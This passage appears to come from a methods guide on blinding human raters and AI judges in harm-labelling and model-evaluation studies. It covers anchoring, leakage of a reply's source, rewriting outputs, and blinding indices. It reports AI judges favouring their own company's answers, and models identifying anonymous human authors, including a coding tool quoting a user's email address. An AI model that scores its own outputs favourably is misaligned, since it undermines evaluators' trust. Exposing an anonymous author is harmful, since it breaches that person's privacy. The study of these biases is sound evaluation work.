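A rater's first label is worth keeping because information shown afterwards can make a good judgment worse. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged from witness statements how likely it was that defendants were guilty. In one case, a supposed AI system gave a verdict opposite to the one the statements supported. Of the participants who judged the case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But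 when the first group then saw the AI's verdict and could respond to it, only 43.2% gave the right answer. Of the 42 people in that group who ended up wrong, 10 had accepted the AI's verdict and 32 had settled on "medium probability", so a team that looked only for copied labels would have missed most of the errors.

A first label isn't always the better one, though. The AI was right in the other two, and 63.2% of the people who had seen its verdicts judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who hadn't yet seen them.

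In another experiment, judging first protected the final answer as well. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a plan and a rationale for each. An answer counted as right if it matched the choice of an expert panel. When the AI's advice was misleading, 53.5% of final answers were right among trainees who judged first, compared with 37.3% among those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first copied the misleading advice in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others. Choosing a rationale may have made them less willing to abandon a sound answer, but neither experiment tested this. Harm labels are unlikely to have a much better standard of correctness than the expert panel used here.

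Labelling blind first can also cause anchoring, because raters may stick to their first score. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw an AI's advice and assessed the case again. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's advice, though their first judgment still had slightly more influence on the result. They moved towards the advice whether it would make them more or less accurate, and it influenced them more under time pressure. Yan found no significant loss from judging first when the advice was good, but the estimate was uncertain enough that a moderate loss is possible.

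A labelling team can measure this risk by showing the girl's age and situation to a third group from the start. If that group averages 5.6 and the blind-first group's second score averages 5.0, the first score probably lowered the second by 0.6 points. The team should use the third group's scores as labels and keep the blind-first scores as a check.

A developer can have an AI judge score the case in two separate prompts, once without the fact and once with it, so that neither score can influence the other. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports "sticky early impressions" among language models playing jurors, and the experiment on revised texts showed that an earlier score in the prompt can bias a judge.

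If the second look adds 30 seconds to each human rating, three raters for each of 10,000 cases will need 250 extra hours. Using the procedure on a random tenth of the cases would take 25 extra hours and still show which facts change the labels. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post on AI evaluation, raises a further objection, that raters who grade alone get no help with a hard task and interpret the guidelines differently. Clear guidelines and worked examples can provide some of that help without revealing anyone's answer to the case.

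### What current studies hide

Some recent studies already hide several fields from their human raters. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared how much chatbots flatter users in consumer apps and through developer interfaces. The conversations resemble the girl's because they came from people asking whether they were at fault in a conflict, often with family or friends. Two people rated a sample of replies to check an AI judge's scores. These raters saw the user's message, the reply and the scoring guidelines, but not the model's name, the access type or other data about the reply.

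*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) did something similar on a much larger scale, with more than 82,000 ratings of harm. The annotators didn't know which model they were rating. They also didn't rate replies to prompts they had written, which is a sensible precaution because someone who has written a prompt to provoke a harmful reply may be inclined to see one.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) hid from raters both the intended label of each dialogue and which turn might be unsafe. The study used GPT-4o to make safe spoken dialogues unsafe by rewriting one turn in each. Five raters then judged each of 160 dialogues. They recognized 97% of the unsafe ones, and Cohen's kappa between raters and intended labels was about 0.84. If the raters had seen the intended labels, that agreement would have been little evidence that the labels were correct.

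The raters also marked about 15% of the safe dialogues as unsafe, and Ivry and Watanabe suspect that the procedure led the raters to read too much into harmless content. One possible reason is that the raters came to expect harm, since 100 of the 160 dialogues were unsafe. Raters can notice such a mix even when the label on each case is hidden, and adding more safe dialogues would give them less reason to expect harm.

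*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) hid three facts from the human raters who scored work that people had produced with AI help: which model the person had used, how the researchers had described it to that person, and what score an AI judge had given the work. The raters' scores correlated fairly well with the AI judge's on an image task (0.575) but poorly on two writing tasks (0.171 and 0.156). If the raters had seen the judge's scores, they might have moved towards them and concealed the poor agreement on writing.

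Other studies leave gaps in their blinding. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the raters judged answers without model names, but each rater had already put all 62 questions to all ten models. A rater who remembered an answer would know which model gave it, so someone else should collect the answers. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) used language models as annotators. It acknowledges that they were not blinded to one of the experimental conditions, and that this may affect comparisons with the others.

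Partial blinding can also be deliberate. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), AI judges rated descriptions of short clips without knowing which system had written them, but they saw each clip's type because the established scoring method requires it. The judges then scored the same answers again with one layer of information removed. Any labelling team could use this method to find out how a single field affects its scores.

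### Disputed fields

Reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether a field passes the test. One team member may argue that a Catholic family would take the girl's break with her father especially hard, so her religion raises the risk, and another may call that a stereotype. It often helps to look for the fact the field is meant to indicate, which here is whether her father might put her out of the house or her relatives might refuse to take her in. If the record contains that information, raters can see it without learning her religion. If it doesn't, raters would only be using her religion to guess at it.

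Whether to tell raters that a human or an AI wrote the reply is harder to decide when the label is about blame. Some people think software can't deserve blame, while others would hold a chatbot to the standard of a human adviser. A rater's score can't resolve that disagreement, and may only reflect which side the rater takes. The team could instead ask how far the reply fell short of what a careful adviser would have written, and use a separate label for who should be held responsible.

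If rewording doesn't help, the team can show the field to a random half of its raters and publish both sets of labels. Averages of 4.1 and 4.2 would mean the dispute hardly matters for that dataset. With averages of 3.0 and 5.0, anyone training a model on the labels would need to know which set they were using.

The people responsible for how the labels will be used should make the final decision about which fields raters see, before seeing any scores. They should consult people it affects, such as speakers of a dialect or professionals who work with teenagers. A company shouldn't decide alone what the raters of its own model will see, because the choice can determine the result. In Kempermann and colleagues' experiment, including the profiles of highly vulnerable users lowered chatbots' safety scores, so a developer has a clear motive to leave them out.

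Raters shouldn't choose the fields case by case either, but they often notice problems that nobody foresaw. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes research on "criteria drift", in which people refine their criteria as they grade and discover some of them only by seeing particular outputs. A team can use a pilot round to revise its guidelines in response, as *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* did after the first 40 cases. Once the team has fixed its target and its list of visible fields, it should relabel the pilot cases or drop them, because their first labels may answer a different question.

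## Can raters work out the source anyway?

Hiding the name of the model that wrote a reply removes only the most obvious clue to its source. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how well AI does professional work. Experts in 44 occupations compared unlabelled pieces of work, such as reports and slide decks, by people and by seven AI models. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't alter the style or content, and they acknowledge that experts may therefore have recognized some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

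Faults can identify a model too. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDFs until the researchers changed its instructions. An expert who had disliked three documents with black squares might have marked down a fourth before reading it, without knowing that GPT-5 had made any of them.

Citations can reveal a source because each AI search tool has its own habits about what it cites and how. Length can also reveal it if one model always writes more than the others. A file name can include the author's name, as in Popov's experiment with AI judges, and a rater who collected the answers may remember which source gave each one.

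### What a model can tell from one text

People need experience with a model to recognize its style, but a language model may have been trained on a lot of other models' writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave leading models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples to compare it with.

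Some language models are very good at telling AI writing from human writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. A judge this capable would probably recognize a chatbot's reply even if its source were hidden, unless someone changed the reply.

For a harder test, the researchers had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models which company's model had written each one. They also used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

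| Model asked | Right company (texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models) | Right company (texts by eight other companies' models) | Right ICML reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 5.4% |

The three best models gave similar reasons for their answers. They associated OpenAI's GPT models with hedged claims, Claude with dry wit and a charitable view of opponents, and Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. They also cited GPT's curly quotation marks and missing comma before "and" in lists, Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude's spaces around dashes.

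The models were much worse at recognizing text from other companies' models. The three best attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that Moonshot may have trained Kimi on Claude's outputs. Even a wrong guess can bias a label, because a judge that mistakes Kimi's text for Claude's could score it higher because of Claude's reputation.

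The models could seldom name the exact version. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. An AI judge may therefore be less likely to work out which model wrote which reply when a company compares its own Model A and Model B than when it compares itself with rivals, at least while both models are new. The judge might recognize the company's style in both sets of replies without being able to tell the versions apart.

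With human authors, success depended on how familiar the model was with the person. The researchers gave each model only a name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. Outside academia, it named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent activity there. A model probably wouldn't recognize the girl who asked about her father unless she posts a lot online.

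Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The test of AI companies used whole stories and articles, so a judge may do worse on a three-sentence chat reply.

### Does a judge use what it can recognize?

Developers can no longer assume that removing a model's name from the prompt blinds an AI judge. But a judge that is only scoring harm isn't told to look for clues about authorship, and may not infer it at all. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, asked models directly who wrote each text and told them to answer even when unsure. They also had the models list the evidence first, which raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at recognizing human ideas in AI-written prose by more than 10 percentage points.

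A model may favour its own answers without recognizing them as its own. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare unlabelled answers to doctors' clinical questions. The answers came from those three models and OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although physicians rated them lowest.

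GPT-5.5 may have recognized its own answers, but it may also have favored their style or agreed with their content. If a model has learned something false about a drug, it will tend to repeat the error in its answer, and the same error will lead it to rate that answer as accurate, even if it doesn't recognize the answer as its own.

GPT-6.1 Sol favoured its own family's texts in Popov's experiment but was poor at naming companies in the test by Desai and colleagues. These results also give some reason to doubt that self-preference depends on recognition. A model might prefer writing like its own without being able to identify its source.

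Using a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison would help with all three explanations, but a Claude judge might still favour Kimi K3 if the two write alike. The developer should also run the judge without access to account information. In an early trial by Desai and colleagues, the coding tool Claude Code was asked who had written a text that was the account holder's own, and it quoted the account holder's email address.

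### How often clinicians guess right

Human raters can also be good at working out the source. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which six senior UK diabetes clinicians answered questions that patients might ask about their glucose readings. They then rated one another's answers and those of a system based on GPT-5.1. The answers carried only codes for the case and question. With each rating, the clinicians also guessed whether a human clinician or a language model had written the answer, or said they weren't sure.

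Raters identified the source correctly in 697 of 864 ratings (80.7%), were wrong in 100 and were unsure in 67. When they made a guess, they were right 87.5% of the time. Five of the six raters were right in at least 82% of their guesses, while the sixth was right in exactly half, as expected from chance.

Length was probably a large clue. The system's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250. Some raters may also have already known the system's style, because several of the study's coauthors served as raters and its clinician coauthors had given feedback on the system during development. The 80.7% therefore reflects this set of answers more than clinicians' general ability to recognize AI.

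In the main result, the system scored 0.78 points higher than the clinicians on a five-point scale, but the raters usually knew which answers were the system's. Its real lead may have been larger if they were prejudiced against AI, or smaller if they were enthusiastic about a system they had helped to improve. Guo and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such a bias.

Another experiment shows how much recognition can depend on the prompt. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, had 11 AI models write descriptions of imaginary patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. They asked 100 licensed clinicians to rate the descriptions and say whether AI had written them. When the prompt gave only basic facts, such as the patient's age, occupation and type of trauma, the clinicians thought AI had written 78% of the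 descriptions. Adding statements about the patient's symptoms reduced this to 51%. Adding a map of how the patient's memories, beliefs and habits kept the disorder going reduced it to 15%. With this last prompt, clinicians rated descriptions by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 50 times each and never attributed one to AI.

AI wrote every description, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurately the clinicians could identify the source. A clinician who always guessed "human" would have seemed easy to fool here, but would have been right about every human text. The clinicians also rated the descriptions from the fullest prompt more than a point higher on a three-point scale. They may have assumed that a person wrote the good ones, as readers of poetry tend to do.

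A labelling team can't assume its raters will recognise sources as often as raters did in another study. The same model could be easy to recognise in one dataset and almost impossible in another, depending on its instructions and on what else the raters are reading.

### Codes and hidden citations

The easiest precaution is to replace every model name with a code, both in the text and in the file name. The code should change from case to case. If Model B is always "System 2", raters who dislike its first ten replies will soon form an opinion of System 2, just as they would if they saw the model's name.

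Replacing a model's name inside a reply, such as changing "I'm Grok" to "I'm the assistant", does no harm if raters are judging medical accuracy. But if they are judging honesty, and Model B says it is Model A when a user asks which model they are talking to, the replacement hides the lie that raters are supposed to find. The team could instead use consistent false names and tell raters which one would be correct, so they can still judge whether the answer is true.

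Citations pose a similar problem. Feng and colleagues had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers from the four clinical systems, in an identical layout without the systems' names. They randomly assigned about two-thirds of the physicians to see only the text and the rest to see the citations too. The main analysis used the group without citations, because a system's choice of sources and citation style could have identified it.

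However, one of the five questions asked which answer had the more authoritative sources, and another asked which was easier to verify. Physicians without citations had to answer both from the prose alone. OpenEvidence nevertheless had its largest lead on source quality, with wins exceeding losses by 39 percentage points. The physicians may have relied on guidelines mentioned in the text, or a good general impression may have raised the score for sources, as Smith's name raised every rating of the finance paper. It would have been better to ask those two questions only of physicians who could see the citations.

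OpenEvidence also came out ahead among the physicians who saw citations, so showing citations didn't change the main conclusion. But physicians who didn't see them may still have guessed the source. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and an identical layout couldn't hide that. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and the company had emailed the invitations, so some may have suspected that its product was in the test. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller among physicians without accounts. Its users may have recognized its answers, or they may have come to like answers of that kind.

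### Rewriting every output

A more drastic remedy is to give every output the same style. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing AMIE, a Google system that questioned patients by text chat before they saw a doctor. A panel of physicians compared AMIE's possible diagnoses and treatment plans for 98 patients with those of the patients' own doctors. To hide the source, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite everything in a chatbot's style. Each rewritten plan had three headings, each with two steps of 10 to 20 words.

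Rewriting can change what a text means, so the researchers checked the results for 30 patients. They found one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes to existing information in AMIE's 30 outputs, and no such problems in the doctors' 30. Finding none in 30 is reassuring, but it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. The instructions also made some distortion likely. Gemini had to add and remove nothing, yet produce exactly two steps under each heading, which is impossible when a plan has one treatment or five.

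The rewriting didn't fully blind the panel. The physicians guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right. Brodeur and colleagues present the share of all cases guessed correctly, 59%, as a good result, but that figure counts every case without a guess as a miss. Random guessing in 84% of cases would have produced 42%, so 59% is well above chance.

The content probably revealed the source in some cases. AMIE couldn't examine patients or read their medical records, and the panel rated its plans as less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors'. The physicians on the panel also rated AMIE's conversations with the same patients, in which it had discussed possible diagnoses. Anyone who read the conversation first might have recognized AMIE's list of diagnoses.

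Desai and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text could hide its human author from AI. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author's style but keep the meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon each named the right reviewer for about 41% of 398 private peer reviews before rewriting and about 15% afterwards. Rewriting was much less effective on research papers, where Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. It also did little to hide well-known writers. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it recognized 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

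Rewriting keeps the subject matter, which can be enough to identify the source. When Opus 5.5 saw only the title and abstract of a recent paper and had to name two researchers who worked on the problem, it named at least one author of the paper in 53% of cases. Reviewers are also easier to identify when they cite their own work. In a set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did this and 17% of those who didn't. Rewriting might hide a chatbot better than it hides a scientist, because a chatbot has no research career that could identify it, but the chatbot's typical opinions and advice would remain.

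### When style is part of the case

Rewriting makes most sense when the label is about something that style shouldn't affect, such as whether a diagnosis is correct. If raters are judging tone or respect, style is part of the judgment. The company told Model B to sound warm, and a rewrite that removed the warmth would make it impossible to tell whether the instruction had worked. In GDPval, experts particularly liked the formatting and slide layouts in Claude's documents, so giving every document the same look would have hidden one of Claude's strengths.

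Style can also affect harm. The girl read that nobody owes a parent a relationship. A rewrite in neutral language might say that some people choose to limit contact with a parent, which is milder advice and less likely to persuade her. A rater could reasonably give the rewrite a 3 and the original a 6, so the rewrite's score would be wrong for the reply she received.

A team can still remove clues that have no bearing on the label. Standardizing quotation marks, the spacing around dashes, fonts and file names takes almost no effort and would remove some of the clues that AI judges use to tell companies apart. Length is harder to change afterwards, because cutting a reply removes content, but a team that commissions new replies for a test can set a word limit in advance and enforce it for every model and human writer.

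If a team needs labels for both content and tone, raters can first judge a rewritten version of the reply for factual accuracy, then see the original and judge its tone. That way, any clues to the source in the original's style can't affect the accuracy score. Raters should also judge harm from the original, since harm can depend on how persuasive the reply is.

Any team that rewrites replies needs its own check for altered meaning, and a check for clinical changes like the one in the AMIE study wouldn't be enough for harm labels. People can compare each original directly with its rewrite and look for changes in the advice, such as a command that has become a suggestion. Comparing raters' average scores for originals and rewrites wouldn't show whether the meaning had changed. If the originals scored half a point higher for harm, the rewriting might have softened the advice, or it might have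 stopped raters from recognizing a model they distrust.

When replies must keep their original style, outside raters are again safer, because they may notice that a reply is unusually warm without connecting it to Model B. They could still form an opinion of "the warm one" after enough replies, so it also helps to mix replies from several models and give each rater only a few from each.

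## How can leakage and its effect on labels be measured?

A company that replaces its models' names with codes, standardizes their quotation marks and hires outside raters still doesn't know whether the blinding worked. To find out, it has to measure how easily someone could identify the source from the text, how often raters actually do so, and how much a belief about the source changes a label. One of these can be high while another is low. Software may identify Model B by the spacing around its dashes even if no rater has noticed them. A rater may recognize Model B at once and still score it fairly. Even a small leak can matter if raters strongly distrust one of the sources.

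### Testing the text with a classifier

To measure how much raters could learn about a reply's source from what they see, the team can train a classifier on some of the replies, labeled with their true sources, and test how well it predicts the sources of the rest. The classifier should receive everything that raters see, including formatting and file names. The test replies should answer different prompts from the training replies, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorizing how each model answered a particular question.

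With equal numbers of replies from two sources, chance gives 50% accuracy. On 200 test replies the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so luck could explain a result of 55% but not 80%. The team can then remove one clue at a time and repeat the test. Length is a good clue to start with. In Ozcan and Allaf (2026), *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Gemini 2.5 Flash's English answers averaged 547 words, compared with 265 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 288 for GPT-4o. A classifier could probably separate Gemini from the other two by word count alone.

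If a classifier can accurately predict the source of each reply, the replies contain clues to their source, but raters may not use them. Low accuracy doesn't rule out such clues, because a better classifier might find ones that a simple classifier missed. If an AI judge will score the replies, the team should also ask that model, in a separate prompt, to name the source of each one.

### Counting raters' guesses

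To learn what human raters have worked out, the team has to ask them. Suppose raters see 100 replies by an AI and 100 by people, and say who they think wrote each one. These answers are invented:

| True author | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Human | 35 | 45 | 20 |

Statisticians have devised several blinding indices to summarize such a table, mostly for clinical trials, where patients or doctors guess who received the real treatment. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three of them. The Bang index, which dates from 2004, has a separate value for each source:

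Bang index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The score is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40 for the AI's replies and (45 − 35) / 100 = 0.10 for the human replies. A score of 1 means every guess was right, −1 means every guess was wrong, and 0 means right and wrong guesses were equal in number.

The two groups' Bang index values have to be read together, because raters may favour one answer. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe, nearly all patients in both groups thought they had received real acupuncture. All 42 who had received it guessed correctly, giving an index of 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. Of the 21 who had received a sham treatment, 19 also thought it was real, giving an index of −0.81. Because the two groups held nearly the same belief, it can explain little of any difference between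 them.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, therefore compare the groups directly. Applied to authorship, their formula is:

Simple index = share of AI-written cases guessed "AI" − share of human-written cases guessed "AI"

In the acupuncture trial, the equivalent figure is 100% − 90% = 0.10. Petroff and colleagues advise against offering a "don't know" option, because how often people choose it depends heavily on who asks. At two sites of the same heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it. They recommend splitting any "don't know" answers already in the data equally between the two guesses. In the invented example, this gives 70% − 45% = 0.25, which is also half the sum of the two Bang indices. Leaving out the "don't know" answers would give 0.31.

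The James index, from 1996, runs in the opposite direction, from 0 when every guess is right to 1 for supposedly perfect blinding. For two sources and the usual weights, its formula simplifies to:

James index = D + (1 − D) × W / (2E)

D is the share of all answers that are "don't know", W is the share of definite guesses that are wrong, and E is the share that would be wrong if guesses were unrelated to the source. In the example, D is 40/200, or 0.20, W is 55/160, or about 0.34, and E is 0.50. These values give an index of about 0.48.

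The indices can disagree sharply about the same guesses:

| Answers for each source, out of 100 | James | Bang (AI, human) | Simple, don't-knows split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 50 right, 50 don't know | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 right, 85 don't know | 0.85 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 wrong | 1.00 | −1, −1 | −1 |
| The invented example | 0.48 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.25 |

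The James index has the same value when raters guess at random as when half of them know the answer and the rest say they don't. It also treats 100 wrong guesses as perfect blinding. But Arandjelović (2012) points out in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* that people who are consistently wrong have noticed a real difference and attached it to the wrong group. The main advantage of the James index is that it can handle more than two sources. The Bang and Simple indices are more informative for comparing two sources.

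Researchers often call blinding successful if the Bang index is between −0.2 and 0.2, or if the James index is above 0.5. Arandjelović objects that such thresholds have no objective basis, and that one person's answer can change whether blinding counts as successful. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also prefer an estimate with a confidence interval. In the example, the 95% interval is 0.24 to 0.56 for the AI's replies and −0.07 to 0.27 for the human replies. The raters clearly recognized some of the AI's writing, but their small success with the human replies could be due to chance.

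Those intervals assume that every guess is independent, which is reasonable when each patient guesses once. But a rater may guess hundreds of times, and one unusually perceptive rater can raise the overall index. The team should therefore also calculate the index for each rater and base its intervals on the variation between raters.

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), ten cardiologists reviewed initial measurements of heart function and guessed whether an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had made them. They were right in 32% of 3,495 cases, wrong in 24% and unsure in 43%, and the Bang index was below 0.1 for both sources. For the diabetes clinicians who often recognized a chatbot's answers, the average index works out at about 0.69.

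A small test can't establish that blinding held. After scoring the orthodontic answers, Ozcan and Allaf's three raters guessed which of three models had written each of 30 answers, and were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time. All three beat the 33% expected from chance, even though they could also answer "unsure", but Ozcan and Allaf concluded that raters couldn't reliably identify the models. The raters' pooled accuracy was about 42%, with a 95% interval from roughly 32% to 53%, so the test can't rule out either pure chance or a substantial leak.

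### When raters guess from quality

Raters may also infer the source from how good a reply seems. *Beauty Is Human*, the reanalysis of poetry judgments, covers an online test in which people said whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. Of the 9,152 people in the main analysis, 77% judged their own favourite to be human-made, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. The difference was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

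These people chose a favourite after judging the sources, so believing that a human had made a picture could have led them to like it more. In the poetry experiment, readers rated the poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in "human" guesses, after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. Readers may still have formed a belief about the author while reading, and that belief could have affected their ratings.

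The poems also show how raters' habit of guessing "human" for work they like can distort a blinding index. Readers rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones (5.30 against 4.18) and guessed "human" for 61% of the AI's poems and 55% of the human ones. They therefore guessed "AI" for 39% of the AI's poems and 45% of the human ones, which gives a Simple index of −0.06 and looks like nearly perfect blinding. If readers had preferred the human poems, the same habit could have produced a positive index even if nothing in the style gave the AI away. A team that finds an index of 0.25 can't tell from that number alone whether its raters recognized the AI's style or just thought its replies were worse.

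CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, used to include an item on how researchers had assessed the success of blinding. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) dropped the item, citing a lack of empirical evidence for the practice and theoretical doubts about its validity. The 2025 version has not restored it. The EQUATOR Network's explanation of the current guidance, *20b. How blinding was achieved*, notes that people often know how a patient fared by the time they guess which treatment the patient received, so a correct guess may reflect a treatment that works rather than a failure of blinding. It still encourages researchers who run such a test to report the results in full, with their limitations.

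Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, trace the case against testing blinding to the epidemiologist David Sackett. He cited a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. The doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they assumed that the patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin actually worked better, and their guesses were wrong.

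Webster and colleagues think CONSORT was wrong to abandon tests of blinding. If the doctors' beliefs about treatment differed between the two groups of patients, those beliefs could have biased the results even though they were mistaken, and researchers would want to know that. They also describe a trial in which vitamin C seemed to help with colds. The vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebo sweet, and the benefit disappeared among people who had not worked out which they were taking. A labelling team has the same reason to collect annotators' guesses about provenance, provided it doesn't treat every correct guess as leakage.

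Arandjelović suggests comparing treatments only among people who made the same guess. For labelling, this would mean comparing AI and human replies that raters believed were human, then those they believed were AI, and so on. But if raters guess "human" whenever they like a reply, the first comparison will include only replies they liked, whoever wrote them. The comparison would then hide part of any real difference in quality.

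### When to ask, and what else to ask

Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients which treatment they think they received soon after treatment, when any leak has had time to happen but before the treatment has a noticeable effect. Labelling has no such interval, because a rater learns a reply's style and quality by reading the same words.

The team can ask raters to guess a reply's source before they score it. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025), senior radiologists had to say, before making their own diagnosis, whether an AI had produced the diagnostic material. They were right in 27% of cases, wrong in 25% and unsure in 48%. Asking first prevents the score from influencing the guess, but it makes raters think about the source just before they judge. Asking after each score has almost the same drawback, since raters will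 be looking for clues from the second reply onwards.

If the company plans to use the labels, it is safer to ask raters to guess the sources only after they have finished all their scoring. A separate group of similar raters could also guess the sources without scoring anything. Their guesses may still reflect quality, but they won't be trying to stay consistent with a score they have just given. A team can measure how much the timing of the guess matters by assigning it at random. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (2026), on a procedure that affects the lining of the womb, describes researchers doing this with 278 women, assigning 142 to guess early and 136 to guess late.

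Webster and colleagues recommend asking people why they made their guess. "It puts spaces around its dashes" suggests that the style revealed the source, while "it was too kind for a machine" suggests that the rater inferred the source from the quality. Reasons aren't always so clear. In *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* (2026), some patients thought they had received the real treatment because it had helped them, the inference that worried CONSORT. But one patient guessed "control" because the sessions had contained as much massage and discussion as expected. Petroff and colleagues also found that patients sometimes described a guess as definite information.

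### Assigning labels at random

The team also needs to assign true and false labels at random, as in the experiments on relationship advice, because raters' guesses about who wrote a reply don't measure how much that belief changes a score. For each AI or human reply, the team randomly assigns raters to see "Written by an AI", "Written by a human" or no label, and each rater sees the reply only once. The label effect is the average score under the AI label minus the average under the human label.

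The unlabelled group shows what the company's ordinary blinded scores would look like. Only its raters' guesses about the source are useful, since the other raters have been told a source. The team should also look at the label's effect on individual replies, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the average, as they did with AI judges. It should keep every rater in the main analysis, even those who forget the label, because dropping them could make the groups less comparable.

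The poetry experiment had this structure. Some readers were told that every poem was by a named poet, others that every poem was by an AI program, and the rest were told nothing. Poems scored 0.81 points higher with a poet's name than with the AI label. On average, a reader who was told nothing scored the poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-written, after allowing for differences between poems. The two figures are close, but only the 0.81 measures the effect of what readers were told. The 0.89 also includes the effect of liking a poem on whether readers believed a human wrote it. The 0.81 may overstate the effect of an ordinary human label, because the named poets were well known.

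Comparing a blinded round of scoring with an unblinded one isolates the effect of knowing the source only if nothing else changes between rounds. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) first had physicians put their own clinical questions to three AI systems and rate the answers, knowing which system they were using. The physicians later rated answers to new questions without knowing the source. The median score was 4 out of 5 in both rounds. But in the blinded round, other people had questioned the AI systems and put the answers into a standard format, and these changes could have hidden an effect of knowing the source.

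A cover story can deceive raters just as false labels do, even when the answers carry no labels. In *AI in the Hot Seat* (2026), researchers told 30 evaluators that they were comparing the knowledge of twelve fellows (doctors in specialist training), but seven of the twelve sets of answers came from language models. The evaluators were therefore judging AI answers they had been led to think were human, which isn't the same as judging answers of unknown origin.

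A team that uses false labels should get ethical approval first and debrief its raters afterwards. It should tell them which labels were false and why, and let them withdraw their scores. If the cases include harmful advice, the debriefing also has to correct it, because raters who thought a person wrote it may have taken it more seriously. Debriefed raters may distrust later labels, so they shouldn't take part in another experiment of the same kind. The team should also keep scores given under false labels out of training data.

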